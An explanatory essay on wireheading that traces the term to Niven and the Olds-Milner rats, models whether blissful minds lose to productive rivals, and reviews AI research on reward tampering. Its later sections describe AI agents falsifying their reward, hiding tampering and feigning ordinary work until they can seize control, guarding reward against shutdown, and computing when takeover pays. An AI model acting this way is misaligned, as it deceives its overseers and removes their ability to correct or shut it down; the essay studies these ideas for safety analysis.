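# Why blissed-out or wireheaded minds would lose to productive competitors

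## What wireheading is and what selection needs

Wireheading means getting reward or pleasure by acting on the reward mechanism itself rather than on what the mechanism is meant to track. The standard example is a person who runs a current through the pleasure centres of their brain, and a program that overwrites its own score does something similar. According to a long-standing argument, such minds would not last, because they would devote resources to bliss while their rivals grew, and the rivals would eventually hold nearly everything. Some critics expect a wireheaded agent to defend itself competently, some doubt that a capable agent would wirehead at all, and others think that happy minds can still work or that a sensible agent could limit its bliss. But the two sides are often discussing different kinds of minds, and they rarely define "losing".

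### Where the word comes from

Readers usually credit the word to the American science-fiction writer Larry Niven, particularly his novella "The Organleggers". It appeared in *Galaxy* in January 1969 and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging*, became "Death by Ecstasy" in a collection that year. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) summarises the plot. In 2123, a detective finds an old friend, a former asteroid miner, starved to death in an armchair and grinning. A cylinder in the friend's skull, called a droud, has been feeding current to the brain's pleasure centres for weeks. Niven's characters call such people current addicts and think they have only themselves to blame, since everyone who gets a droud knows what will follow.

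Niven's later novel *The Ringworld Engineers* includes the complaint that current addiction "takes users from the labor market" before they die of self-neglect (quoted in Goodreads' *The Ringworld Engineers Quotes*). In the wider series, the habit is so strong and so easy to acquire that it acts as an evolutionary pressure, removing people who lack self-control, which is roughly the argument about selection.

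The fiction drew on experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traces the term to those rats and does not credit Niven. The idea of stimulating the brain through a wire certainly came from the laboratory, even if the term came from a story.

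The meaning has since broadened. Yampolskiy defines wireheading as triggering the reward system directly instead of performing the actions that normally earn the reward. A looser version of this definition includes counterfeit money, cheating in exams, paid-for product reviews and sex with contraception. It is probably too loose to be useful here, because a successful counterfeiter can be rich and well defended. AI researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) treat wireheading as a form of reward hacking, which is scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. On their account, wireheading requires the agent to interfere with how the reward is computed or observed, which other writers call reward tampering. A game-playing program that finds a bug worth a million points is reward hacking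 but not wireheading, because the score still counts what its designers set it to count.

### A signal, a feeling and a drive

"Reward" can mean three different things, and the argument about selection depends on which of them a wirehead controls.

A reward signal is the quantity that trains or steers an agent. In reinforcement learning, it is a numerical score, and a program adjusts its behaviour according to that score. Africa and Ting separate the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on what the agent observes. A wireheading action changes the observation directly, instead of by changing the world as an ordinary action does. In their example, a language model writes a summary, grades it, and receives the grade as its reward, so it can write nonsense and give itself full marks.

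A program can wirehead without feeling anything, as Eurisko presumably did. Yampolskiy describes Eurisko as a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries. It rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule that emerged did nothing but find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which raised its own rating.

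Pleasure is the felt goodness of an experience, and valence is how good or bad an experience feels, from agony to ecstasy. Whether machines have valence is a hard question, but we can study part of it without settling whether they are conscious. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) recommends looking for functional valence, meaning states that shape behaviour as pleasure and pain do, whatever they feel like. Functional valence is the part that matters for competition between minds, because rivals and customers respond to behaviour.

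*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a family of theories on which an experience is pleasant because the subject desires it. In Richard Brandt's version, the subject must want the experience to continue. If he is right, a mind in bliss has at least one motive by definition, unlike the completely inert wirehead people usually picture. Timothy Schroeder holds a related view, that pleasure is the representation of a net gain in desire satisfaction. If so, fairly small changes to existing software agents might be enough to give them pleasure.

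Motivation is the drive to obtain something, and it can be separated from pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the psychologists Robinson and Berridge (2024) call the two "wanting" and "liking". For example, rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine (a chemical messenger) in the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats still made the normal facial expressions of enjoyment, which showed that they liked sugar as much as ever.

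"Wanting" does not have to be conscious either. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes thirsty volunteers who were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After seeing happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered to pay more for it, but their reported mood did not change.

Researchers disagree about how separate the systems for motivation and pleasure are in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) sets out Edmund Rolls's theory that genes specify goals, and that a single specification produces both the effort to reach a goal and the feeling on reaching it. This arrangement is efficient for evolution, and it would explain why people so naturally assume that a creature with all the pleasure it could want must stop trying. A designer of minds could instead specify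 the effort and the feeling separately.

Receiving a reward signal is also different from caring about it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" during training, and that the finished agent need not value the reward. A program that earned points for picking up litter may end up caring about litter rather than the points. Others disagree. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's reply that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. Neither the step from a maximal reward signal to bliss nor the step from bliss to idleness is guaranteed, so each needs its own argument.

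### Four kinds of mind

A self-stimulator gets its pleasure or reward by doing something, such as pressing a lever, using a droud or changing its own reward register. Stimulation therefore competes for time with everything else it could do. Niven's dead miner is an example.

A mind at constant bliss is built or altered to feel as good as possible whatever happens. It has no lever to press, so it spends no time on stimulation, but its feelings no longer carry any information, because a burnt hand and a good dinner feel the same. If such a mind acts sensibly, something other than pleasure must be guiding it, such as a separate "wanting" drive or an explicit list of goals.

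The hedonic baseline is the level of feeling to which a mind returns when nothing special is happening. The philosopher David Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, proposes raising it genetically while leaving the capacity to think and respond intact. The phrase "gradients of bliss" describes the result, in which even bad days are pleasant and good days feel better still. If one option feels like 3 and another like 1, and an engineer adds 10 to every feeling, the options now feel like 13 and 11, and the mind still prefers the first by 2. Staying alive becomes worth more, because every hour does. But the mind keeps its preferences only if the differences between feelings survive the shift. If feelings are compressed near an upper limit, so that the options come out at 13 and 12.99, the mind moves towards constant bliss and has the same problems.

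The patient hedonist wants as much pleasure as possible in the long run, so it works and saves first. Tomasik (2014), an essayist on reducing suffering, describes a similar creature called the belief-based egoist. It has a causal model of the world and tries to maximise the sum of its own future rewards, discounting each by how far off it is. It will go out into the cold to look for food because it expects to feel better afterwards.

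Patience alone does not make a hedonist work, however, as a short proof by Africa and Ting shows. Suppose that the reward for a single step is at most 1, that wireheading always gives 1, that honest work gives at most some smaller amount *w*, and that the agent can wirehead in every state. An agent that works for one step then loses at least 1 − *w*. Later steps can't make up the loss, because the agent could have had the maximum reward at each of them anyway. The result holds for every discount factor below 1, so even an extremely patient agent wireheads at once. A patient hedonist has a reason to work only if one of the assumptions fails. Neglect might cut the bliss short, so that ten years of work now would extend the pleasure from five years to a thousand. Or reward might have no fixed ceiling, so that more resources would allow stronger pleasure or more minds to feel it.

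An objection that is fatal to one of these minds can fail to apply to the others. Death by self-neglect is a serious risk for the self-stimulator, but it has no obvious bearing on a mind with a raised baseline, which still feels worse when it is hungry. The objection that pleasure without variation cannot guide action applies to constant bliss, but not to the patient hedonist while it is still saving for its bliss. The patient hedonist becomes vulnerable when it decides that it has saved enough.

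Writers on both sides conflate these minds. Yampolskiy quotes one anonymous author who thinks that wireheads "could be more active and more productive" than their ancestors, and another who imagines a civilisation of them "blissing out" all day while robots feed them. They could both be right, though they seem to disagree, because the first describes something close to a raised baseline and the second something close to constant bliss. Pearce similarly complains that critics respond to any proposal to abolish suffering by thinking at once of the lever-pressing rat, of soma (the pacifying drug in *Brave New World*), or lately of an AI that games its own score.

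### What selection needs

The claim that blissful minds would lose is about a population over time. Selection changes the make-up of a population when variation, inheritance, and a lasting difference in growth are all present.

Variation means that some minds pursue bliss more than others do. If every mind wireheaded on the same day, they might all die out, but no competitor would have displaced them.

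Inheritance means that a member's successors resemble it in the relevant respect. Without it, wireheading can persist even if wireheads have no children. If one child in twenty becomes a wirehead regardless of what its parents were like, 5% of every generation will be wireheads.

The difference in growth has to last because its effect comes from compounding. Suppose two groups start at equal size, and one grows at 3% a year and the other at 2%. After a century the faster group is about 2.7 times as large, and after a thousand years it is about 17,000 times as large. If the growth rates become equal after fifty years, the ratio stays at about 1.6. Even in the thousand-year case, the slower group keeps growing while its share of the total shrinks to almost nothing. For the slower group to disappear, the two groups must also depend on something limited, such as land or energy, or the larger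 must decide to take what the smaller has.

Among people, growth means having children. Demographers can measure it with a fertility ratio, which is a group's average number of children divided by that of the general population. A group with a ratio of 0.5 would halve its share in a generation if all its children took after their parents and it gained no recruits. Real inheritance is less reliable because it depends on both genes and upbringing, and children may turn out differently from their parents. Children are also more likely to inherit susceptibility to a habit than the habit itself. Tomasik suggests that if a drug is common enough in a species' environment, evolution will eventually favour individuals that do not find it very rewarding.

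For firms, and for the space-colonising agents in arguments about the far future, growth means reinvestment. A firm can put its profits into new factories and equipment or spend them on comforts, and a colonising agent can build more probes or stop to enjoy the star it has reached. Firms pass on their habits imperfectly, through staff, routines and imitation. A digital agent might do much better because, as Tomasik points out, it could store its goals with error correction. A slight preference for growth could then last longer than any human tradition would.

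AI systems spread by being copied, retrained or kept in use. Variation comes from differences between models. Inheritance is exact when an operator copies a model and partial when a developer trains a successor by similar methods or on the older model's output. People do most of the selecting, much as breeders do with livestock, and they select for what they can see. Yampolskiy notes that nobody would have a reason to pay for machines that satisfy themselves and ignore instructions. *Do bots feel bad?* similarly argues that a system prone to something like panic does not belong in a hospital, whether or not it feels anything. Neither objection would apply to a system that did its job well in a state of bliss.

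A productive competitor is one that turns more of its resources into further resources or copies. In the simplest case, an agent spends a share *b* of its income on bliss and reinvests the rest at a rate of return *r*, so it grows at (1 − *b*) × *r*. With a return of 5%, an agent that spends a fifth of its income on bliss grows at 4%, and a rival that spends nothing on it grows at 5%. Bliss can slow an agent down by using up resources, which raises *b*, or by making the agent worse at using what is left, which lowers *r*. The self-stimulator may suffer from both. For a mind with a raised baseline, *b* could be close to zero, and whether it falls behind would then depend on whether feeling good lowers *r*. The patient hedonist keeps *b* at zero until it stops saving. The definition doesn't depend on how the competitor feels, so a productive competitor could be perfectly happy.

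## The case that blissful minds are displaced

Several writers have contributed parts of the argument that blissful minds lose out, and the parts come to four premises:

1. Bliss uses up time or resources, or it blunts the signals that guide action.
2. This loss makes a blissful mind grow more slowly than its rivals.
3. Successors inherit the tendency towards bliss, so the slower growth continues.
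4. Nothing shields the slower grower from the consequences.

Tomasik supports the first two premises by calling wireheading "evolutionarily maladaptive". Reward signals motivate behaviour that helps an organism survive and reproduce, but an organism that can fake the signals will do that instead. An addict who cares more about the next dose than about food, sex or power is less likely to have descendants. A light-seeking robot that finds a lightbulb may press itself against the bulb forever and do nothing else.

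A mind in constant bliss can be at a disadvantage even if its pleasure uses no resources, because it would lack pain. Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* describes pain, alongside learning, as a way of getting an animal to avoid whatever has just harmed it.

Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, and a co-author suggest that species able to hack their own rewards may have gone extinct, which would explain why wild animals rarely do it. This is a guess, and Tomasik offers the simpler explanation that most animals are not clever enough to know how. The rarity of wireheading in nature is therefore weak evidence that selection removed wireheads.

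The usual model for the last premise is competition between societies. Nick Bostrom observes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that when one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. They won because there were more of them, not because they were worse off, so the example shows only that wellbeing does not protect a group from being displaced.

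Assadi also describes a possible future in which agents spread through space and gradually lose out if they use resources for anything except copying themselves. In that future, an agent that spent a fifth of its income on cathedrals would do as badly as one that spent the same share on bliss. Tomasik similarly says that many human values now resemble wireheading, since a competing species without them would have an advantage. If the argument is a reason to avoid bliss, it therefore seems to be a reason to avoid music too.

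### The arithmetic

If a mind that reinvests everything grows at a rate *g*, one that spends a share *b* on bliss grows at (1 − *b*)*g*. The odds of the blissful type are its size relative to its rival's. After *t* years of continuous compounding, the blissful mind has grown by a factor of exp((1 − *b*)*gt*) and its rival by exp(*gt*), so the odds have been multiplied by exp(−*gbt*).

With *g* at 5% a year and *b* at 20%, the odds fall by about 1% a year. If the two populations again start out equal, the odds are about 1 to 2.7 after 100 years and 1 to 148 after 500, when the blissful type has less than 1% of the total. Because only the product of *g* and *b* matters, the same share of spending on bliss would take 2,500 years to produce this result in an economy that grows at 1% a year.

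Blunted signals have a similar effect. If a mind spends nothing on bliss but makes worse decisions, and so grows at 4.5% instead of 5%, the odds reach about 1 to 12 after 500 years.

However, the same habit may not remain a disadvantage for five centuries. Assadi points out that technology currently changes too fast for selection to finish spreading the institutions and practices best suited to it. Most people are also far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can survive despite practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi thinks both conditions may be temporary, since technological progress could slow down and population could catch up with wealth. The survival of many disadvantageous pleasures today is therefore weak evidence against the argument.

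The formula also assumes perfect inheritance. Suppose instead that one in every thousand productive minds turns to bliss each year and never turns back. With the same *g* and *b*, the blissful share settles at 10%, because new converts make up for the slower growth. In general, this share is the yearly conversion rate divided by *gb*, so if 1% or more of productive minds convert each year, the blissful type takes over completely.

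According to Turchin, the most dangerous form of wireheading would be simple to use and would spread as knowledge, like a recipe. Its users would want to share it, and it would become common before its harms appeared. Turchin thinks it could lower fertility and lead people to neglect their health, and so contribute to the collapse of a civilisation. But Turchin considers it very unlikely to cause extinction by itself, since it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at once.

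Productive minds can also convert to bliss without deciding the outcome. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that kept growing although many members left, because the average woman had nine children. Whether bliss disappears depends on whether productive minds grow in number faster than bliss recruits them, which the four premises alone don't establish.

### A simulation of satisfied but poor agents

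*Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* (Sandberg and Fabiano, 2017) describes a simulation in which an agent can be satisfied while doing badly. Sandberg and Fabiano were interested in drugs that might change how much people care about one another, not in wireheading.

The standard run had 100 agents. Each agent had its own values, which determined how much it wanted good or bad outcomes for itself and for others. In each of 5,000 rounds, every agent played ten two-person games against random partners and was given two scores. Vitality measured the benefit the agent actually received, while satisfaction measured how good the outcomes were according to its own values. At the end of each round, agents moved their values towards those of agents that seemed more satisfied. Values also had a 1% chance of changing randomly.

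When low vitality had no consequences, the population settled into one of two states. In the first, agents wanted good outcomes for themselves and for others. In the second, which Sandberg and Fabiano call sadomasochistic, agents wanted bad outcomes for everyone, including themselves. Agents in the second state were highly satisfied despite having almost nothing, because they got the outcomes they wanted.

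Sandberg and Fabiano then removed agents whose vitality fell below a threshold, usually the bottom 5%, and replaced each with either a typical human agent or a copy of a random agent. This almost always broke up the sadomasochistic state and left only the prosocial one stable. They write, "Agents cannot survive on subjective satisfaction alone." With a threshold close to 1%, however, the population became a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents. They suspect that the realistic threshold is below 5% and quite possibly below 1%, because death rates in most developed countries are fairly low even among the poorest.

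The result partly supports the displacement argument. Selection on resources can get rid of minds that are satisfied and poor, but it may not do so if it is weak, as it probably is in rich societies.

The result is harder to apply to actual wireheads. Satisfaction in the model always depends on a game's outcome, so no agent can give itself a perfect score. If one could, the others might rush to copy it, and the published runs don't show whether poor agents would be removed faster than the copying spread. The population also stays at 100, so there is no compounding growth. The model leaves out conflict between groups, which is how Bostrom's laggard countries fail.

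### When the slower grower survives

Bostrom's laggard suffers because its neighbours can invade it or force it to change. If its property were completely secure, only its share of the world economy would shrink. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islanders may have had this kind of protection. They could remain hunter-gatherers because farmers did not yet have the ships to reach them.

Distance might also protect blissful minds in space. In the simulations of *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), dominant civilisations left large gaps in which small ones could survive. But secure property doesn't protect a mind's share of what nobody owns yet. A blissful mind might keep its own star for billions of years while its rivals took all the others, though this would be a loss to it only if it wanted more stars.

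Assadi lists a strong advantage for defence as one of three things that could stop competition from determining the future, along with world government and strong coordination between separate powers. Suppose competition is bound to determine the future if all three are missing. Then someone who thinks each has a 50% chance of being missing, given that the ones before it are missing, should put the chance that competition determines the future at 12.5% or more. This is the chance that competition shapes the future in ways almost nobody would have chosen, and whether blissful minds would be displaced still depends on how much bliss reduces their ability to compete.

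That cost is much lower if a mind eventually has enough bliss and stops increasing its spending on it. The formula assumes that this spending rises in step with income. Suppose instead that a mind starts with 100 units of wealth, earns 5% a year, and always spends 1 unit a year on bliss, which is a fifth of its income at first and a tiny fraction later. Its wealth falls to about 80% of the wealth of a rival that spends nothing on bliss, and then stays at that ratio. If it kept spending a fifth of its income, the ratio would fall to 1/148 after 500 years. However, growth may consist of making more minds. If every new mind needs its own unit of bliss, the cost rises with the population and the original formula applies again.

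Rivals can also become satiated, and may then not bother to take what the blissful have. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity makes conflict less attractive, because rich people place less value on each extra dollar. But this is a fact about human psychology, and Assadi warns that it could change. Competition would presumably favour rivals who never felt they had enough.

A limit on space has mixed effects. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) uses the standard logistic equation, in which a population of size *n* grows at the rate *gn*(1 − *n*/*K*). Growth stops when *n* reaches *K*, the largest population the environment can support. If two types of mind have separate territories, each eventually fills its own, though the slower-growing type takes longer.

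If the two groups share a territory, the ratio between them stops changing once the territory is full. Suppose they grow at the earlier rates of 5% and 4%, and start at equal size with a combined 1% of the maximum population. The blissful group ends up outnumbered by about 2.7 to 1, and the ratio never gets near 148 to 1. This limit protects the blissful group only if minds keep their places or pass them on to their own kind. If places regularly become vacant and anyone can claim them, the faster-growing group will tend to fill more of them, and the blissful group will keep shrinking.

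Fast growth can also be a weakness. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) argues that a civilisation with development problems like ours could not sustain exponential expansion. A rival that grows at 5% until it ruins its environment may do worse than a contented neighbour that grows at 1%. The second premise therefore has to be about growth over the whole period, including any collapses.

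*The Selfish Machine* argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI systems as long as people domesticate them by choosing which ones to copy. That could change if AIs ended up "going feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

Finally, a blissful mind may have no rivals. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single independent agent at the top. A blissful singleton would have no outside competitor, so it could stagnate for a very long time without being overtaken.

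### Does bliss explain why aliens are silent?

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations, although the galaxy seems old enough for one to have spread across it. One proposed answer is that they all wirehead. Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that aliens "just get addicted to computer games" rather than blowing themselves up. Evolved minds pursue cues of survival and reproduction, such as tasty food and attractive mates, and technology for faking these cues improves faster than minds evolve resistance. In his account, most intelligent species gradually die out as they spend more on their pleasures and less on their children.

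The displacement argument is a serious problem for this explanation, as Miller partly recognises. If personality is heritable, some lineages will resist the temptation and their descendants will take over. Miller expects these lineages to develop a horror of virtual entertainment and contraception, and imagines that the aliens we finally meet will be "dead-serious super-parents".

Displacement could be quick by astronomical standards. Suppose that only one in a billion members of a civilisation abstains, and that the ratio of abstainers to everyone else grows by 1% a year, as in the earlier example. Abstainers would make up half the population after about 2,100 years. Turchin also expects natural selection to overcome widespread wireheading eventually, but is unsure whether humanity would have enough time to adapt. The whole civilisation, including its abstainers, might collapse before then.

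Dougan's own answer to the paradox has the same weakness. Dougan argues that comfortable, technologically advanced species stop having enough children, and projects that the human population will fall to 10 million by 2549 if average fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman. But a single average doesn't account for groups that keep having large families. A group of 100,000 people growing by 1% a year from now would number about 18 million by 2549.

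Even if most civilisations succumbed to bliss, one exception might fill the galaxy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. Each 10-kilogram probe would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which is very little for an advanced civilisation. Ivliev therefore thinks it is a strong assumption that every civilisation would refuse to expand. A civilisation could devote nearly all its resources to life at home and still send out a few probes as a backup.

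If each of 100 civilisations independently had a 99% chance of wireheading, the chance that they all would is 37%. With 1,000 civilisations, it is about 0.004%. The explanation works much better if civilisations are rare, but then their rarity is most of the explanation. It also works if the expanding civilisations are hard to see, and Ivliev expects them to expand quietly, using small machines that hibernate for long periods.

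The other way to save the explanation is to deny that the civilisations are independent. *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox* (2010) speculates that any beings able to rewire themselves would retreat into virtual worlds and reprogram their goals until they could never want to leave. But a single group that stayed outside could still spread.

A civilisation governed by one AI might have no such group. Turchin suggests that an AI acting as a world government could suddenly wirehead itself and halt, probably along with the robots it controlled. But this would explain a silent galaxy only if nearly every civilisation handed control to such an AI and every one of those AIs halted before sending out any probes.

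## The case that a wireheaded agent would defend itself

Turchin imagines an AI that wireheads itself and halts, which would make it an easy target for any rival. But an agent with maximum reward can still lose it, because someone might switch the agent off or repair the reward mechanism. If the agent cares about future reward and sees the danger coming, it has a reason to protect itself. Several computer scientists have formalized this argument. If they are right, a wirehead could be a much more formidable competitor than Niven's dead miner.

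### The delusion box

The best-known model comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealized mathematical learner that no real computer could run. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives each a probability of being the true environment. It then predicts the likely results of each possible action, assuming it will make the best choice at every later step. Each step has a utility, normally between 0 and 1, and a weighting determines how much later steps count. The agent picks the action with the highest expected weighted total.

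Ring and Orseau then add a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world and can change observations before the agent receives them. The agent sends the box a program with every action. The initial program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. The box stands for anything that might let a real agent control its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that issues its reward or, in Africa and Ting's example, permission to grade its own work.

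The paper compares four agents, which differ only in what they count as utility and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent's utility is a number between 0 and 1 that it receives as part of each observation, and it programs the box to replace that number with 1. To see when it would try the box, let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries the box, it can expect at least *P*, because the box pays 1 if it exists. If it doesn't, it can expect *r* in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, for a total of at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). Trying the box is therefore better when *P* > *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

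With *r* at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67, and with *r* at 0.9, it is about 0.91, so an agent that already does well needs to be more certain before it gambles on the box. These thresholds are upper limits, because the derivation assumes that an agent that is wrong about the box might get nothing ever again. If a failed attempt instead loses the agent only one step's reward, and it looks 1,000 steps ahead, the attempt is worthwhile at a probability of about 0.1% when *r* is 0.5 and about 0.9% when *r* is 0.9. Giving an agent high rewards is therefore not much of a safeguard if it loses little by experimenting.

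The goal-seeking agent wants to reach some goal once, and judges from its observations whether it has. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than doing the work. If faking them takes 3 steps and the work takes 10, the box is worth trying once the probability that it works exceeds 2⁻⁷, or just under 1%.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses its next observation. It programs the box to produce something monotonous.

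The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Ring and Orseau argue that it would not use the box consistently, because the box would show it only what the agent itself had just programmed. The other three agents seek observations with a certain content, which the box can forge, but this one seeks information that it doesn't already have. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes other designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

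### When something can destroy the agent

Up to this point the agents are immortal, so using the box has no downside for them. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's own program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. Their main result is that the best possible reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent.

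An intact reward-seeker sets the box to give a reward of 1 at every step. If the environment overwrites its program, the agent becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact. The survival agent scores itself the same way and looks equally far ahead, so the two agents make the same choices.

This result depends on special conditions. The agent's program can only be the original or the simpleton, so partial damage is impossible. The proof covers only an agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Most importantly, the agent must still receive true information. The box falsifies the reward but leaves the rest of the observation unchanged, so the agent can receive the maximum reward while still watching for threats.

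Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-seeker differs from a human drug user because it can still reason and perceive. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker are closer to the human case. They have to replace the world's output with their own, which blinds them, so they must choose between enjoying the box and looking out for danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first find a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before turning to the box, or it might ignore the box and pursue its goal in the real world.

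The result therefore doesn't apply to Niven's miner, who was too absorbed in pleasure to think about food. It applies better to a mind at constant bliss, if the mind can plan. Such a mind's feelings don't change when it is in danger, but it can still predict that one plan will give it ten years of bliss and another a thousand.

### A fortress around the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn what its reward depends on. People might send it a reward to show that they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent could conclude that sending the reward had satisfied them, and no observation could prove it wrong.

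An example in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* shows how this leads to wireheading. An AI gets a reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The AI can't yet tell whether the reward depends on the person or on the state of the camera. It can find out by gluing a photograph of a smiling face onto the camera. If the reward keeps coming, the AI has learned that only the camera matters, and it no longer needs people.

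Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
4. It can test this hypothesis cheaply.
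5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one whenever winning is possible.

The first four explain why the agent would learn to control its own reward, and the last two explain why people would fail to stop it.

Some of these assumptions can fail. Cohen accepts that a program that has only seen chessboards may never consider that its reward comes from a memory cell, because "the world is a chess game" is a much simpler theory. An agent with a short planning horizon may decide the experiment isn't worth running. Turner also objects that a trained agent need not care about reward at all. Cohen replies by describing an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. It can succeed only by working out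 what produces reward and then pursuing it, and Cohen expects it to try this strategy elsewhere. The reply is fairly convincing for agents that keep learning from reward while they work, but weaker for an agent whose training has finished.

If the assumptions hold, the wirehead keeps strengthening its defenses, because once its reward is at the maximum, it can gain only by making the reward last. An agent with a 1% chance of losing its reward each year can expect to keep it for about 100 years, and cutting the risk to 0.1% extends this to about 1,000. As the agent has no other use for energy, it would use a great deal to reduce the risk even slightly. In the University of Oxford article, Cohen describes the agent building "an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors", partly in case a comet hits them. It would eventually outcompete people for energy and leave them unable to grow food.

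This reverses the displacement argument, because the wireheaded agent is now the one that expands. But continually expanding its defences may alarm others, and a careful agent would stop when further expansion would provoke more danger than it prevented. Cohen's sixth assumption removes this worry when the others are humans, who are assumed to be much less capable, but not when they are rival AIs of equal ability.

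A wirehead might also put off its bliss, like the patient hedonist described earlier. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an AI that expected people to shut it down for tampering would wait until it had a workable plan to take over. Until then, it might pursue ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion. Africa and Ting's proof that even a very patient agent wireheads at once does not apply here, because it assumes that the agent can always wirehead later, which is false if people could shut it down first.

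### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach took the opposite view in a tongue-in-cheek tweet. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the easygoing hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* applies this to an AI whose job is to make paperclips. The AI would see how much work it takes to turn the universe into paperclips, and would alter itself to stop caring about them. The same article quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which clever machines compare doing a task with getting out of it, and choose whichever is easier.

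Nobody has proved the Lebowski Theorem, despite its name. It is strongest as a claim about what an agent would do first, since falsifying a sensor or editing a counter is faster and less risky than converting the solar system into something else, according to a forum discussion of *The Lebowski Theorem*. One objection in that discussion is that the argument seems to assume a lazy AI. Effort matters to an agent only if it lowers the agent's reward or uses up something the agent needs, and an agent with full reward and plenty of spare energy has little reason to conserve it.

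The larger problem is that keeping the reward may be hard even if obtaining it is easy. Another commenter expects that if an AI openly hacked its reward, people would turn it off within a few days. But if it first built a second AI to look after its reward, it could "sit at max reward until the sun burns out". Bach's agent might then be as idle as he says, but anyone who wanted its resources would have to deal with the second AI.

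Bach is right about an agent that only wants a counter to reach the highest value the memory can hold and doesn't care how long it stays there. That agent has nothing left to do after the first edit. Ring and Orseau's agent collects a new reward at every step, so it always has something to lose.

### What makes a wirehead idle or defensive

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how an agent's planning horizon and the threat of shutdown together affect its incentive to seize control. In the model, the agent earns one unit of reward per step, and at each step people shut it down with probability *p*. It can end this risk forever by seizing control, at a one-time loss of reward. The model is about misaligned AI in general, but it also fits a wirehead whose reward is fixed at 1.

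The agent's patience is its discount factor, *γ*. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward one step later is worth 99% as much. The agent does better by fighting if the cost is below

*γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

The first term is the value of all the reward that follows a takeover, and the second is the value of carrying on under threat. With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the limit is 99 − 50.25, so the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to be safe. With *γ* at 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up about 3.7. With *γ* at 0.5, it would not fight even if the risk were 50% per step. With no threat, the formula gives −1 for any *γ*, because fighting wastes a step and gains nothing.

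In this model a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look better than it is. If a failed takeover meant destruction, the agent with *γ* at 0.99 and a 1% risk would need at least a 51% chance of winning for fighting to be worthwhile, even if the fight had no other downside. A weak wirehead that understood its position would probably hide or bargain.

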